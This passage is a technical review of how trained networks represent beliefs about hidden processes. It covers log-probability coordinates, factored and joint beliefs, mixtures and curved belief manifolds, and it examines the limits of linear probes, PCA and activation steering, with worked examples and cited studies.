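Distinguishing b from log b requires a process whose beliefs spread over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The two-state example can produce such beliefs if its tokens are less informative and its switches rarer. Suppose A emits a 1 with probability 0.6, B emits a 1 with probability 0.4, and the state switches with probability 0.001. Each token then moves the log-odds by only 0.405, but the evidence builds up over dozens of tokens, and the belief in A can range from 0.002 to 0.998. The probabilities 0.98 and 0.998 differ by only 0.018, but in log-odds they are as far apart as 0.5 and 0.91. A network that used log-odds would keep them well apart, and a linear probe for b would fail visibly near 0 and 1.

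Making the tokens sharper instead would be of limited use, because the belief would then jump between values near 0 and near 1 and spend little time in between. A straight line can pass through two clusters however far apart they are, so R² would be high for either layout. Researchers could address this by sampling histories evenly across the range of beliefs and reporting the error separately for each part of the range.

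We could not use the weak-token process to distinguish b from log(bE), because its next-token probabilities stay between 0.4 and 0.6, where the logarithm is almost linear. To distinguish them, we need a token whose probability comes close to zero. Suppose we add a rare third token that only A can emit. Its probability is a constant times the probability that the process will be in A at the next step, so its logarithm is the logarithm of that belief plus a constant. An optimal network would have to represent this quantity linearly in its last layer. But training would put only weak pressure on the network to get it exactly right, since a rare token contributes little to the training loss.

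In random-random-XOR and the FRDN process, both from the comparison of architectures, the next-token probabilities don't determine the belief. The softmax therefore constrains only part of the belief, and the network could store the rest as either probabilities or log-probabilities. In random-random-XOR, the tokens can also rule out a state completely. The log-probability of that state is then minus infinity, which no network could store exactly, although it could use a large negative number instead.

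### Theorems about log-posteriors

Two recent theorems conclude that the representations in language models are linear in log-posteriors. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model text as the product of hidden discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, which generate both the context and the next token. If c stands for the values of all the concepts and x for the context, their result is that the final representation is approximately

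A log p(c | x) + constant

where log p(c | x) is a list with one entry for every possible combination of values, and A is a fixed matrix.

The proof starts from the same equation as the softmax derivation above. One side is linear in the representation, and the other is the logarithm of a sum, in which each value of c contributes p(y | c)p(c | x) to the probability of the next token y. The logarithm of a sum doesn't normally split into separate logarithms. It does if only one value of c could have produced the token, because the sum then has a single term, as with the rare token that only A emits. Liu and colleagues extend this to cases that are nearly like that, and they need several assumptions to do so:

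- The output vectors of the tokens must be varied enough to span the representation space.
- The context and the next token together must leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
- On its own, any one token must say almost the same about the concepts as any other.
- Given the context, changing the next token must not change the log-posteriors by much.

The first assumption is mild, but ordinary HMMs violate the second and third. In the running example, let the concept be the state that emits the next token. After a 1 followed by a 0, the probability is 0.416 for A and 0.584 for B, which is close to maximal uncertainty. A single token is also very informative. If A and B start out equally likely, a 1 raises the probability of A to 0.8 and a 0 lowers it to 0.2.

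*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version with a separate log-posterior for each concept, which is more convenient for extracting concepts one at a time. The proof assumes that the context alone leaves almost no uncertainty. The running example never meets this condition, because even after an endless run of 1s there is a 13% chance that the next token will come from B. The paper also builds an extraction method on the theorem and reports advantages over sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for the job, on several families of language model. These results make log-posteriors a plausible description of concepts that the text makes obvious. But HMMs are valuable test cases because uncertainty remains, and neither theorem applies under those conditions.

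### Straight lines in the activation and in the belief

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) describes each output distribution by two sets of coordinates. The primal coordinates are the activation. The dual coordinates are the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. Each set determines the other if the token vectors are varied enough, but a straight line in one is generally a curve in the other.

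The dual coordinates are linear in the next-token probabilities, which for an optimal predictor are bE. In the last layer, the dual coordinates are therefore linear in the belief b, while a probe or a steering vector works in the primal coordinates.

In an optimal Mess3 network, a belief certain of state 1 and a belief certain of state 2 both give token C a probability of 0.114, and so does the belief halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5, 0). But the activation halfway between the two beliefs' activations averages their logits, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities and rescaling. This raises the probability of token C to 0.161. The belief that matches this prediction is about (0.464, 0.464, 0.072), which puts 7% on state 3 even though both original beliefs rule it out.

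Park and colleagues observed the same effect in trained models. In a model that matches images to captions, a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more probable halfway between the activations for "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end. Halfway between them in the dual coordinates, the model instead gave a mixture of black dogs and white dogs.

They also prove that steering in the dual coordinates reaches a chosen value of a linear probe with the least possible change to the output distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution to the new one. Adding a fixed vector to the activation does not guarantee this. These results depend on a softmax acting directly on the activation, so they apply to the last layer but not to earlier layers, where much of the belief update happens.

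### Linear recurrences with a softmax readout

If log coordinates suit both the evidence and the output, a very simple network might predict well with them, and *Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports that it can. Its networks update their hidden state by a purely linear rule and apply a softmax only at the end. Networks with hand-chosen weights and networks trained on data both came close to optimal prediction on HMM sequences. The trained networks also developed low-dimensional representations of the state probabilities.

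A linear rule of this kind can't do the exact update in either coordinate system, because updating probabilities requires a division and updating log-probabilities requires the non-linear transition step. A network can therefore predict almost perfectly, and show a recognisable belief shape, without computing the exact posterior in any form, so low prediction loss is weak evidence about which coordinates it uses.

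Work on the outputs of full-size language models also favours logarithms. For an HMM with d states, the probabilities of futures given histories form a table with a row for every history and a column for every future. Predictions are linear in b, so every row is a linear combination of the same d rows and the table has rank at most d. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) points out that the same table for a language model does not have low rank. If we sample different histories, their likely futures hardly overlap, so no row is a combination of the others.

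Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that tables of log-probabilities are close to low rank across a wide range of models. When the components are ordered from largest to smallest, their size falls off as a power of their position. If the exponent is above one half, a fixed number of components gives a fixed accuracy no matter how large the table grows. The exponent was slightly above one half for most of the trained models, including the 7-billion-parameter OLMo (0.536). It was only about 0.374 for an untrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo, so the structure comes from training. The output layer's limited width does not explain the structure, because it restricts the logits for the next token but not those for tokens further ahead.

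They also prove that exact low rank in this sense is equivalent to a small recurrent model. Its hidden state is a vector, which each token multiplies by a token-specific matrix, and a softmax of a linear readout gives the next prediction. An HMM updates its unnormalised belief bT(x) in the same way. The main difference is that the readout gives probabilities directly in an HMM and logarithms in the recurrent model. For natural text, the logarithmic version appears to be far more compact. These measurements used only the models' outputs, so they show that a compact linear state would account for the predictions reasonably well, but not whether any layer of the network holds one.

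## Beliefs about several independent parts

A network can store a belief as logarithms without losing information. It can also store a separate belief about each part of a process. If the parts run independently, the belief about the whole process is the product of these beliefs, so the network has all the information it needs to predict. But a linear probe cannot multiply them, so it will fit the belief about the whole process badly.

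### The joint belief as a product

When two copies of the two-state process run side by side, each emits its own 0 or 1 at every step, and the observer receives a single token that stands for the pair. If the first copy has emitted 1, 1 and the second 1, 0, the belief in A is 0.919 for the first copy and 0.416 for the second. The joint belief about both copies is a table with four entries.

| | second copy in A | second copy in B |
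|---|---|---|
| first copy in A | 0.382 | 0.537 |
| first copy in B | 0.034 | 0.047 |

Every entry is the product of two separate probabilities, such as 0.919 × 0.416 = 0.382.

In their 2026 paper on factored representations, Shai and colleagues give the condition under which the belief remains a product of beliefs about each part. For each token x, every entry of the joint matrix T(x) must be a product of entries from smaller matrices, one for each part. If the belief b is a product before the token arrives, then bT(x) and the sum that normalises it are also products. Dividing bT(x) by that sum gives a product of beliefs, each of which can be updated by Bayes' rule independently of the others. The argument requires the starting belief to be a product, but updates of this kind also tend to push slightly correlated beliefs back toward products.

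A network could store the whole table, which is the joint representation, or only the separate beliefs, ideally in subspaces at right angles to each other, which is the factored representation. If part n has d_n hidden states, the two need different numbers of dimensions:

joint: (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

For the two copies this is 3 against 2, which hardly matters. For ten parts with three states each, it is 59,048 against 20.

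The separate beliefs are sums of entries in the table, such as 0.382 + 0.537 = 0.919. Shai and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind always exists, and that it loses no information as long as the joint belief is a product. The reverse map, from the separate beliefs to the joint belief, is not linear. The probability that both copies are in A equals the probability that the first is in A when the second is certainly in A, but is zero when the second is certainly in B. An affine map gives the first copy's probability the same weight in both cases, so it can't match both.

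### What a probe for the joint belief reports

The size of the misfit is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a network stores N independent beliefs, each spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and a researcher fits a linear probe to their product. The product has a mean of (1/2)^N and a mean square of (1/3)^N, so its variance is (1/3)^N − (1/4)^N. The best affine approximation weights each belief by the average product of the others, (1/2)^(N−1). A uniform belief has a variance of 1/12, so the N terms together have a variance of (N/3)(1/4)^N. Dividing the second variance by the first gives

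R² = (N/3) / ((4/3)^N − 1)

| Number of parts | R² of the best linear probe for the product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.20 |

A linear probe for each separate belief would score 1 in every row. The network that scores 0.52 therefore tracks the process exactly, but a researcher who saw only that score might conclude that it tracks the process roughly. More data would not raise the 0.52.

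A linear probe for the separate beliefs can't distinguish a network that stores them separately from one that stores the joint belief. The separate beliefs are linear functions of the joint belief, so the probe succeeds in both cases. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to probe for the joint belief or count the dimensions that the activations occupy.

Using log-probabilities would remove the difficulty, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. If a network stored the log-beliefs of every part, the logarithm of the joint belief would be a linear function of the stored values.

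### Five hidden parts and 433 tokens

Shai and colleagues tested which layout trained networks use. They ran five processes in parallel: three copies of Mess3, with three sub-tokens each, and two of the Bloch Walk, with four each. Mess3 was noisier than in the 2024 experiment, with each state emitting its own sub-token 60% of the time. The five sub-tokens combine in 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 ways. Each combination became one token with an arbitrary number, so the numbering did not show which tokens shared sub-tokens. A start-of-sequence marker brought the vocabulary to 433 tokens.

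Each part has a three-dimensional description, so the joint belief varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while the separate beliefs vary in a total of 5 × 2 = 10. Activations rarely spread evenly over their dimensions, so Shai and colleagues used PCA to count how many directions are needed to explain 95% of the variance. A joint representation would need 135 directions, and a factored one would need 10.

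The main network had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, and trained on sequences of eight tokens. Before training, its activations took about 100 directions to describe. That count fell below 10 early in training, then rose slightly and levelled off at 11 while the loss kept falling slowly. Linear regression recovered the belief about each of the five parts, and its error fell throughout training. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) recovered five such parts without labels, though less precisely.

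This network had only 120 dimensions, so it could not have held a joint representation that needs 135. Wider networks therefore provide stronger evidence. Their residual streams had up to 480 numbers, more than enough for all 242 dimensions, but their activations still stayed close to the factored count. Training on sequences of 33 or 101 tokens made no meaningful difference.

To find where each belief lay, Shai and colleagues held the sub-tokens of four parts fixed and varied those of the fifth. They subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting and applied PCA to what remained. Repeating this for every part gave five candidate subspaces. After training, the subspaces' separate dimension counts added up to 14, while the combined data needed 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. This doesn't show that they were perpendicular, since two lines only a few degrees apart also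 span a plane. A direct measure of overlap is better evidence. It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 when one contains the other, and it dropped markedly for all ten pairs of parts, but only in the first two directions of each subspace, where the beliefs should be.

The division into parts was already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up before any layer runs. After training, the embedding matrix had about 12 directions of appreciable size, which is the number needed to keep the sub-tokens apart (two for each three-token part and three for each four-token part). Different directions sorted the 432 tokens by the sub-tokens of different parts. This shows that the network separates the evidence about each part from the start, although an embedding can't hold a belief because it describes only one token.

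The softmax could be a less interesting reason for the low count in the last layer, where Shai and colleagues took their main measurements. When the parts are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Twelve directions are enough to represent these terms exactly. A network could use a joint belief in its middle layers and still need only about twelve directions for its output. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the residual stream tends to carry forward what earlier layers wrote, so a joint belief would add to the count unless it took up very little of the variance. As with a single Mess3 process, the experiment also can't distinguish beliefs about the parts from forecasts of their next sub-tokens.

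A linear probe for the joint belief about all three parts would be a useful additional check. After two tokens from the Mess3 parts used here, the best such probe would reach an R² of only about 0.69 if the activations held only the three separate beliefs, and close to 1 if they held the joint table. The probe could also detect a joint belief stored in directions with little variance, which a count of directions at 95% of the variance can miss.

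All the recurrent networks held the five beliefs in linearly recoverable form, but the number of directions needed for 95% of the variance varied. A plain recurrent network with 32 numbers per layer needed about 10, one with 64 needed about 16, and an LSTM spread its activations more widely even at 32. All needed far fewer than the 136 directions that a joint representation would require in this version of the experiment. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the difference from transformers comes from the architecture or from how training proceeded.

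### Parts that influence one another

Separate beliefs can suffice even when the parts are not independent. Shai and colleagues also arranged the five processes in a chain, in which the sub-token from one part selects the matrices that the next part uses. For instance, a Mess3 part might keep its state 70% of the time after one sub-token and 78% of the time after another. The parts affect each other, and their histories are correlated. But the observer sees every sub-token in the full token, so it knows which matrices applied and can update each belief separately. The trained transformer again needed about 10 directions, and linear regression again recovered all five beliefs.

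The joint belief is no longer the product of the beliefs about each part when the parts share uncertainty. Suppose an observer of the two-copy process learns only whether the two sub-tokens match. If each copy is equally likely to be in A or B and the sub-tokens match, the probability that the copies are in the same state rises to 0.68, but the probability that either copy on its own is in A stays at 0.5. Predicting from the separate beliefs therefore gives a 0.5 chance of another match, while the correct figure is about 0.54.

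Shai and colleagues created shared uncertainty by adding noise. With probability ε, a random token replaced the true one, and the network was not told when this happened. This noise ties the parts together, as the example of the two copies shows when half of all tokens are noise. Before the next token, the belief in A is 0.9 for the first copy and 0.5 for the second. The pair 0, 1 then arrives. If the first copy is in A, its 0 is surprising, which suggests that the whole token is noise and that the 1 is weak evidence about the second copy. If the first copy is in B, the 0 is unsurprising and the 1 is stronger evidence. The probability that the second copy is in A is therefore 0.59 if the first is in A and 0.68 if the first is in B, a difference that a separate belief for each copy cannot express.

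A factored representation loses accuracy in this setting. Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels (ε) from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With ε up to 0.05, the final layout differed only slightly from the noiseless one. From 0.1 upward, the activations gradually spread into more dimensions as the loss fell further. Even at the highest noise levels, the final spread of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

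Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias toward factoring, meaning that training favours factored solutions even where others would predict better. The evidence for an early factored phase is strong, but it is less clear that this phase reflects a preference. Separate beliefs probably account for most of the achievable improvement in prediction, and gradient descent tends to fix large errors before small ones. A network could then pass through a factored phase because learning the correlations between parts improves prediction less and takes longer. Either way, a researcher who probes a partly trained network, or one trained on data with weak correlations, should expect separate beliefs and a poor linear fit to the joint belief.

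### Mixtures of processes

Ray, Riechers and Shai describe a mixture, such as their mixture of two Mess3 processes, as one large HMM that contains the hidden states of every component process and has no transitions between components. The number of hidden states in this HMM is the sum of the components' numbers, rather than the product as it is for independent parts.

As before, w is the probability that the first component is active, and c is the belief over its states given that it is active, so this component's entries in the full belief are w times c. Splitting the belief into w and c would save no dimensions.

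The belief update is also simpler in the full form. For each token, the update multiplies each component's entries by that component's own matrix, independently of the others, and then divides all the entries by the same number. Ray and colleagues note that predicting a linear layout amounts to assuming that the network updates its representation linearly, apart from this rescaling, and that it reads off token probabilities linearly. The softmax violates the second assumption, so theory doesn't settle whether the layout will be linear.

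If the network does store the full belief, each component's weighted beliefs form a cone. The belief c is a point in a triangle, and multiplying it by w shrinks the triangle toward the origin. As w runs from 0 to 1, the triangles sweep out a cone with its tip at the origin. With two components, the weights add up to one, so a history at the tip of one cone is on the base of the other.

Ray and colleagues found this shape in their two-Mess3 transformer, which had four layers and was trained on sequences of 127 tokens. Both components used the same three tokens, so no single token could reveal the source. A linear map from the activations after the third layer recovered two cones filled with the Mess3 fractal. When they kept only histories that left little doubt about the active component, the activations occupied fewer dimensions, and the cone of the unlikely component shrank to its tip. A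 network trained on many sources might therefore use several dimensions for each source, with only a few sources active at any time.

Here the linear probe has the opposite blind spot. The full belief is linear in such a network, and so is w, which is just the sum of one component's entries. But the belief within the component is wc divided by w, and a linear probe can't divide. If c varies independently of w, and the other components' entries give no information about it, the best linear probe for c has

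R² = (mean of w)² / (mean of w²)

This is 0.75 when w is spread uniformly from 0 to 1. As evidence accumulates, w settles near 0 or 1, and the score falls to 1/K for K equally common components (0.5 for two). On sequences where w is close to 1, wc is nearly the same as c, so the same kind of probe would work almost perfectly. The remedy is to fit the probe only on inputs where the component is clearly active. In the two-Mess3 mixture, the score would be higher than the formula suggests, because both components interpret the same tokens and their within-component beliefs tend to move together.

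Behavioural evidence also shows that networks infer which source is active. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected loss of an optimal network trained on sequences from N coins with different biases and then shown tosses of a fair coin. Chance patterns mislead the network at first, then the expected loss falls as the tosses reveal the coin's bias. The paper compares this curve with that of trained networks. But a loss curve shows only that the network uses the information, and it would look the same for any layout of the weights.

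### The choice of target

Whether a belief counts as linear depends on which version of it the researcher looks for, as with the colour and ownership of Othello pieces. The versions below contain the same information, assuming that the joint belief is the product of the beliefs about each independent part and that no component of the mixture has zero weight.

| What the network stores | Linear probe recovers | Linear probe falls short on |
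|---|---|---|
| joint belief about independent parts | joint belief, separate beliefs | |
| separate beliefs about the parts | separate beliefs | joint belief |
| full belief about a mixture | full belief, component weights | beliefs within components |
| component weights and beliefs within components | both of these | full belief |

A poor fit to one target is therefore weak evidence of a non-linear encoding until the researcher has tried the other targets. Trying them takes very little work for a synthetic process, because they can all be computed from the same known matrices. For a language model, nobody knows in advance how the source of the text divides into parts or components, so a probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong division.

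When the possible sources form a continuous range, the full belief may not fit in the network. Ray and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias could be any number between 0 and 1. The belief is then a curve over the possible biases, determined completely by the numbers of heads and tails. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads after h heads and t tails is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), which no affine map can compute from the two counts. A network that kept only these counts would still predict perfectly, but a linear probe would recover the counts exactly and the probability only approximately. Ray and colleagues leave open whether trained models store such beliefs or compute them from running tallies.

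## Curved sets of beliefs, and what PCA makes of them

Beliefs about a continuous quantity, such as a coin's bias, often depend on only one or two numbers. An observer of noisy measurements may be unsure only of their average, or of their average and spread. As those numbers change, the activations that encode the belief move along a line or surface that may be curved.

### How one parameter traces a curve

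Suppose a process emits whole numbers from 0 to 999, and an observer's forecast of the next one is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 100. The forecast is a list of 1,000 probabilities, but only μ varies, so the possible forecasts form a one-dimensional path. The path is curved, because the straight line between the forecasts centred on 300 and 700 doesn't pass through the forecast centred on 500. The midpoint of that line is an even mixture of the two forecasts, with two humps and a standard deviation of 224.

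A network that held an exact linear copy of these probabilities would therefore have activations on a curve. A linear probe could still recover μ exactly, because the mean is a weighted sum of the probabilities. Steering μ linearly would be harder. The curve changes direction, so no fixed vector added to the activation would raise μ by 50 from every starting point.

The curvature also depends on the coordinates. The logarithm of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is, up to a constant,

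yμ/σ² − y²/(2σ²)

for each number y. This is linear in μ/σ² and 1/σ², so in log-probability coordinates the whole two-parameter family lies on a flat plane, and changing μ alone gives a straight line. Normal forecasts do not have to be curved in a network's activations, and whether they are is a matter for experiment.

### A language model estimating a mean and a spread

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, ran the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained language model. They prompted it with comma-separated whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so they could compare its output after each comma directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely. A sample of that size gives only a rough outline of a bell curve, so the researchers infer that the model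 is biased toward expecting normal data.

They then recorded activations for means from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and for standard deviations from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In a PCA plot of layer 14, near the end of the network, each series formed a smooth, strongly bent curve, and the two curves were roughly perpendicular. Plots for other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families looked similar.

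Adding the two curves together doesn't reproduce the full surface. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for a new mean and standard deviation by adding the shift along one curve to the shift along the other, but the predictions didn't match the true averages. We should expect some interaction because the formula above divides μ by σ², so the same change in the mean shifts the log-probabilities four times as much at a standard deviation of 50 as at 100.

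"Belief" has a looser meaning here than for an HMM, because nobody knows what the model assumes about the source or can compute the posterior it should have. When the true mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the mean of the output followed quickly, while its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. An observer who assumed a single unchanging normal distribution would have adapted far more slowly, and after 300 numbers from the new source would estimate a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196. As with Mess3, the experiment also can't separate a belief about the source from a forecast of the next token, since each determines the other.

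### Linear field probes

Sarfati and colleagues read the mean from the activations with a linear field probe, a method from *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026). A field probe has a separate direction for each value of the mean, whereas an ordinary linear probe uses one direction for all values. The field probe's directions should change gradually as the mean changes.

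1. Choose a grid of values, here the nine means 300, 350, …, 700, and record activations for each.
2. Fit one linear classifier to all nine. The score for value μ is w(μ)·a, where a is the activation and w(μ) is that value's direction. A softmax turns the nine scores into probabilities.
3. Compute the cosine between every pair of directions. For unrelated categories, such as cats and horses, the cosines need not follow any order. For a field, they should fall off smoothly with the distance between values.
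4. Estimate a direction from its neighbours, such as w(350) from w(300) and w(400), and compare it with the trained one.
5. Train a two-way probe on one neighbouring pair, such as 300 and 350, and apply it to pairs further along.
6. Find the principal directions of the table of cosines. Their number indicates how many independent directions the field uses.

The classifier's accuracy on held-out activations rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing. The directions varied smoothly, and the two-way probes worked only for nearby values.

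Sarfati and colleagues take this local transfer as a sign of curvature, but a straight line could produce it too. A probe that separates 300 from 350 has a threshold at about 325. If the mean were laid out along a straight line, 500 and 550 would both fall above that threshold, and the probe would score 0.5 on them. To isolate curvature, a researcher would have to refit the threshold for each pair, or check only whether the probe still ranks the larger mean higher. It always would on a straight line, but on a half circle the order would reverse by the far end.

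For a given activation a, the scores w(μ)·a form a function of μ, perhaps a bump centred on the model's current estimate. Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of the directions w(μ) determines which functions a linear probe can read. If all the directions lie in a three-dimensional subspace, for instance, every function the probe can produce is a weighted sum of the same three functions. A linear probe for an HMM's belief is a simple case, with one direction per hidden state.

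A replication from May 2026, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1*, found the same curves, smooth directions and local transfer. It did not reproduce how closely the interpolated directions matched the trained ones, even with the original code. Sarfati and colleagues had also reported that the field uses more dimensions in later layers and then fewer at the last layer. The replication traced this pattern to the fitting procedure, since training the same probes with a different optimiser gave a field that used few dimensions at every layer. A field probe's directions therefore depend partly on how the researcher fits it, so their geometry does not directly measure the network's.

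### Steering along a line and along the curve

To test whether the curvature matters for the output, Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the model's forecast from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by changing last-layer activations. The usual method adds half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. This moved the mean but made the forecast much wider than the intended standard deviation of 100. They then fitted a spline, a smooth curve through a series of points, to the average activations for the means in between. Moving along the spline shifted the mean and kept the spread close to 100. The two methods differed in the same way in the replication. Steering along gradually changing probe directions also preserved the spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

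The widening may come from slightly heavy tails in the model's output distribution. Only the final normalisation, the linear map that gives each token its score, and the softmax follow the last layer. Ignoring the normalisation, the halfway activation averages the two sets of log-probabilities, as it did for Mess3. For exact normal distributions with equal spread, this gives exactly the normal distribution centred on 500. But suppose the model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over all 1,000 numbers. The standard deviation at either end would rise only from 100 to about 105, while the halfway forecast would have a standard deviation of about 194. Slightly heavy tails are enough to make straight-line steering fail because logarithms magnify differences between tiny probabilities.

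The straight line's failure is more informative than the spline's success. The spline passes through the average activation for prompts whose true mean is 500, so the forecast at that point is almost certain to be centred on 500.

The same caution applies to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), which studied the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on weekdays, months, letters and ages. A typical prompt asked what day comes four days after Monday. The researchers fitted a spline through the average activation for each answer, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months. When they moved the activation along a straight line between two answers, probability jumped between non-adjacent answers, and some went to unrelated tokens. When they moved it along the spline, probability passed through the intermediate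 answers in order. On average, outputs along the spline were 2.8 times closer than those along the straight line to the distributions the model produces without intervention.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, specifying a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to stay on the spline. The resulting paths resembled the spline more than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is better evidence that the output depends on the curve, because the search did not use the intermediate averages. However, they searched only within 32 of the directions in which they had fitted the spline.

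Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, point out that such methods need labelled averages and advance knowledge of whether the values form a line or a loop. They instead propose learning the geometry with an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and reconstructs them. Learning the geometry is only worthwhile where the curve bends appreciably. A common measure of the bend is the distance along the curve divided by the straight-line distance, which is 1.11 between the ends of a quarter circle and 1.57 for a half circle. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses this ratio to predict where curved steering will help, and reports that the curved and straight paths nearly coincide when the ratio is low.

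*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports many values of this ratio well above 1 for concepts such as power-seeking, and concludes that activation space is not flat. But it measures the curved distance in activation units and the straight distance between an autoencoder's compressed codes. If decoding doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 even in a flat space, so a high value doesn't by itself establish curvature.

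### A character count on a helix

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents this count along a curve, yet a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the probe's typical error would be about five characters, similar to what they got from a classifier with a separate direction for each count.

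The counts, however, lay along a curve rather than a straight line. After the activations were averaged for each count, PCA on the 150 averages needed six components to capture 95% of the variance, and the first three showed a curve like a helix. Replacing the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model put the line break, so the model uses this subspace.

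Gurnee and colleagues explain the bending as a compromise. On a straight line, neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so 150 of them would need a very wide range of activation sizes. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps neighbours distinct while all the activations stay about the same size. It also lets the model compare two counts by rotation. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a small offset, with the curve for the line width, which makes them respond when the line is nearly full.

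### What PCA reports about an arc and a helix

The table gives PCA results for points spread evenly along some simple curves. The helix makes three turns and rises by one radius in total. The last column gives the R² of the best linear probe that predicts a point's position along the curve from all components.

| Curve | First component | Second | Third | Linear probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quarter circle | 96% | 4% | | 0.999 |
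| half circle | 84% | 16% | | 0.986 |
| three-quarter circle | 67% | 33% | | 0.90 |
| full circle | 50% | 50% | | 0.61 |
| helix, three turns | 47% | 46% | 7% | 1 |

Each curve has one parameter, but PCA finds two or three components. The number of components is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not the number of quantities that vary. A researcher who saw two components for the half circle might look for a second variable that doesn't exist.

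The second component of the half circle is the height above the line joining its ends. This height is the same at 45° as at 135°, so the two halves of the curve would overlap in a plot of this component alone. The component holds 16% of the variance but has no correlation with position. For the helix, variance is an even worse guide to position. The first two components hold 93% of the variance, but their plot is nearly a circle traced three times, so points one full turn apart almost overlap. A linear probe for position on those two components reaches an R² of only 0.09. Adding the third component, which holds the other 7% of the variance, makes the probe exact.

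PCA uses only the variances and correlations of the coordinates, so it can't distinguish datasets that differ only in other ways. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with three datasets that have identical principal components: an ordinary oval cloud, a combination of several clouds, and a single continuous line in the shape of a dinosaur.

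PCA's results also depend on the choice of data. Gurnee and colleagues averaged away everything except the character count before they applied PCA, so their 95% refers to the variance among the averages. In raw activations, the same curve could account for a far smaller share of the variance and rank below components that reflect the topic of the text. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, applies PCA to COCONUT, a language model that does some of its reasoning in hidden vectors rather than written words. The top two components separate early reasoning steps from late ones, but the average paths of runs with correct and incorrect answers overlap. A difference between them could still appear in lower components.

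### Smooth curves from random drift

PCA can also draw an elegant curve from data with no structure beyond gradual change. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, work out the case of a random walk, where each position is the previous one plus a fresh random step. With many steps and far more dimensions than steps, the walk's position along component k follows a cosine wave that completes k half-cycles from start to finish. The share of the variance in component k is

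6/(π²k²)

or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves very closely.

A plot of the second component against the first is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. It looks a lot like the half circle. The first axis accounts for 80% of the variance visible in the two-component plot for the walk and 84% for the half circle. But the plot leaves out 24% of the walk's total variance and none of the half circle's.

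The waves arise because random steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two positions grows with the number of steps between them. PCA generally produces such waves when the similarity between data points falls steadily with their separation. Dyer and Kording discuss work by Shinn in which PCA gave oscillating components for signals that were merely smooth, or that had the same shape at slightly different times. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the case of shifted signals. If a neuron's response is z(t + τ), where τ is a small delay, it is approximately z(t) + τz′(t). The delays differ between neurons, so the rate of change z′ appears as a second component even though there is only one signal.

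Activations often drift as text accumulates in a prompt, so an arc across token positions is weak evidence that the network tracks a belief. The curves for the mean and the standard deviation in Llama compare separate prompts, so this drift can't explain them. But similar means should give similar activations, and that alone could produce an arc in a PCA plot. The character-count curve is also close to the generic pattern, since plain waves explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. Here the interventions are much better evidence than the shape.

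*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) shows how to handle such a curve. It applies PCA to the outputs of small transformers at successive training checkpoints, and the resulting paths have turning points. The paper warns that a random walk would have turning points too, and it treats these as meaningful only because the networks' error on unfamiliar tasks changed direction at the same time. The curves also changed considerably with the spacing of the checkpoints, so repeating PCA on a different sample of points is a useful check.

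### Non-linear alternatives to PCA

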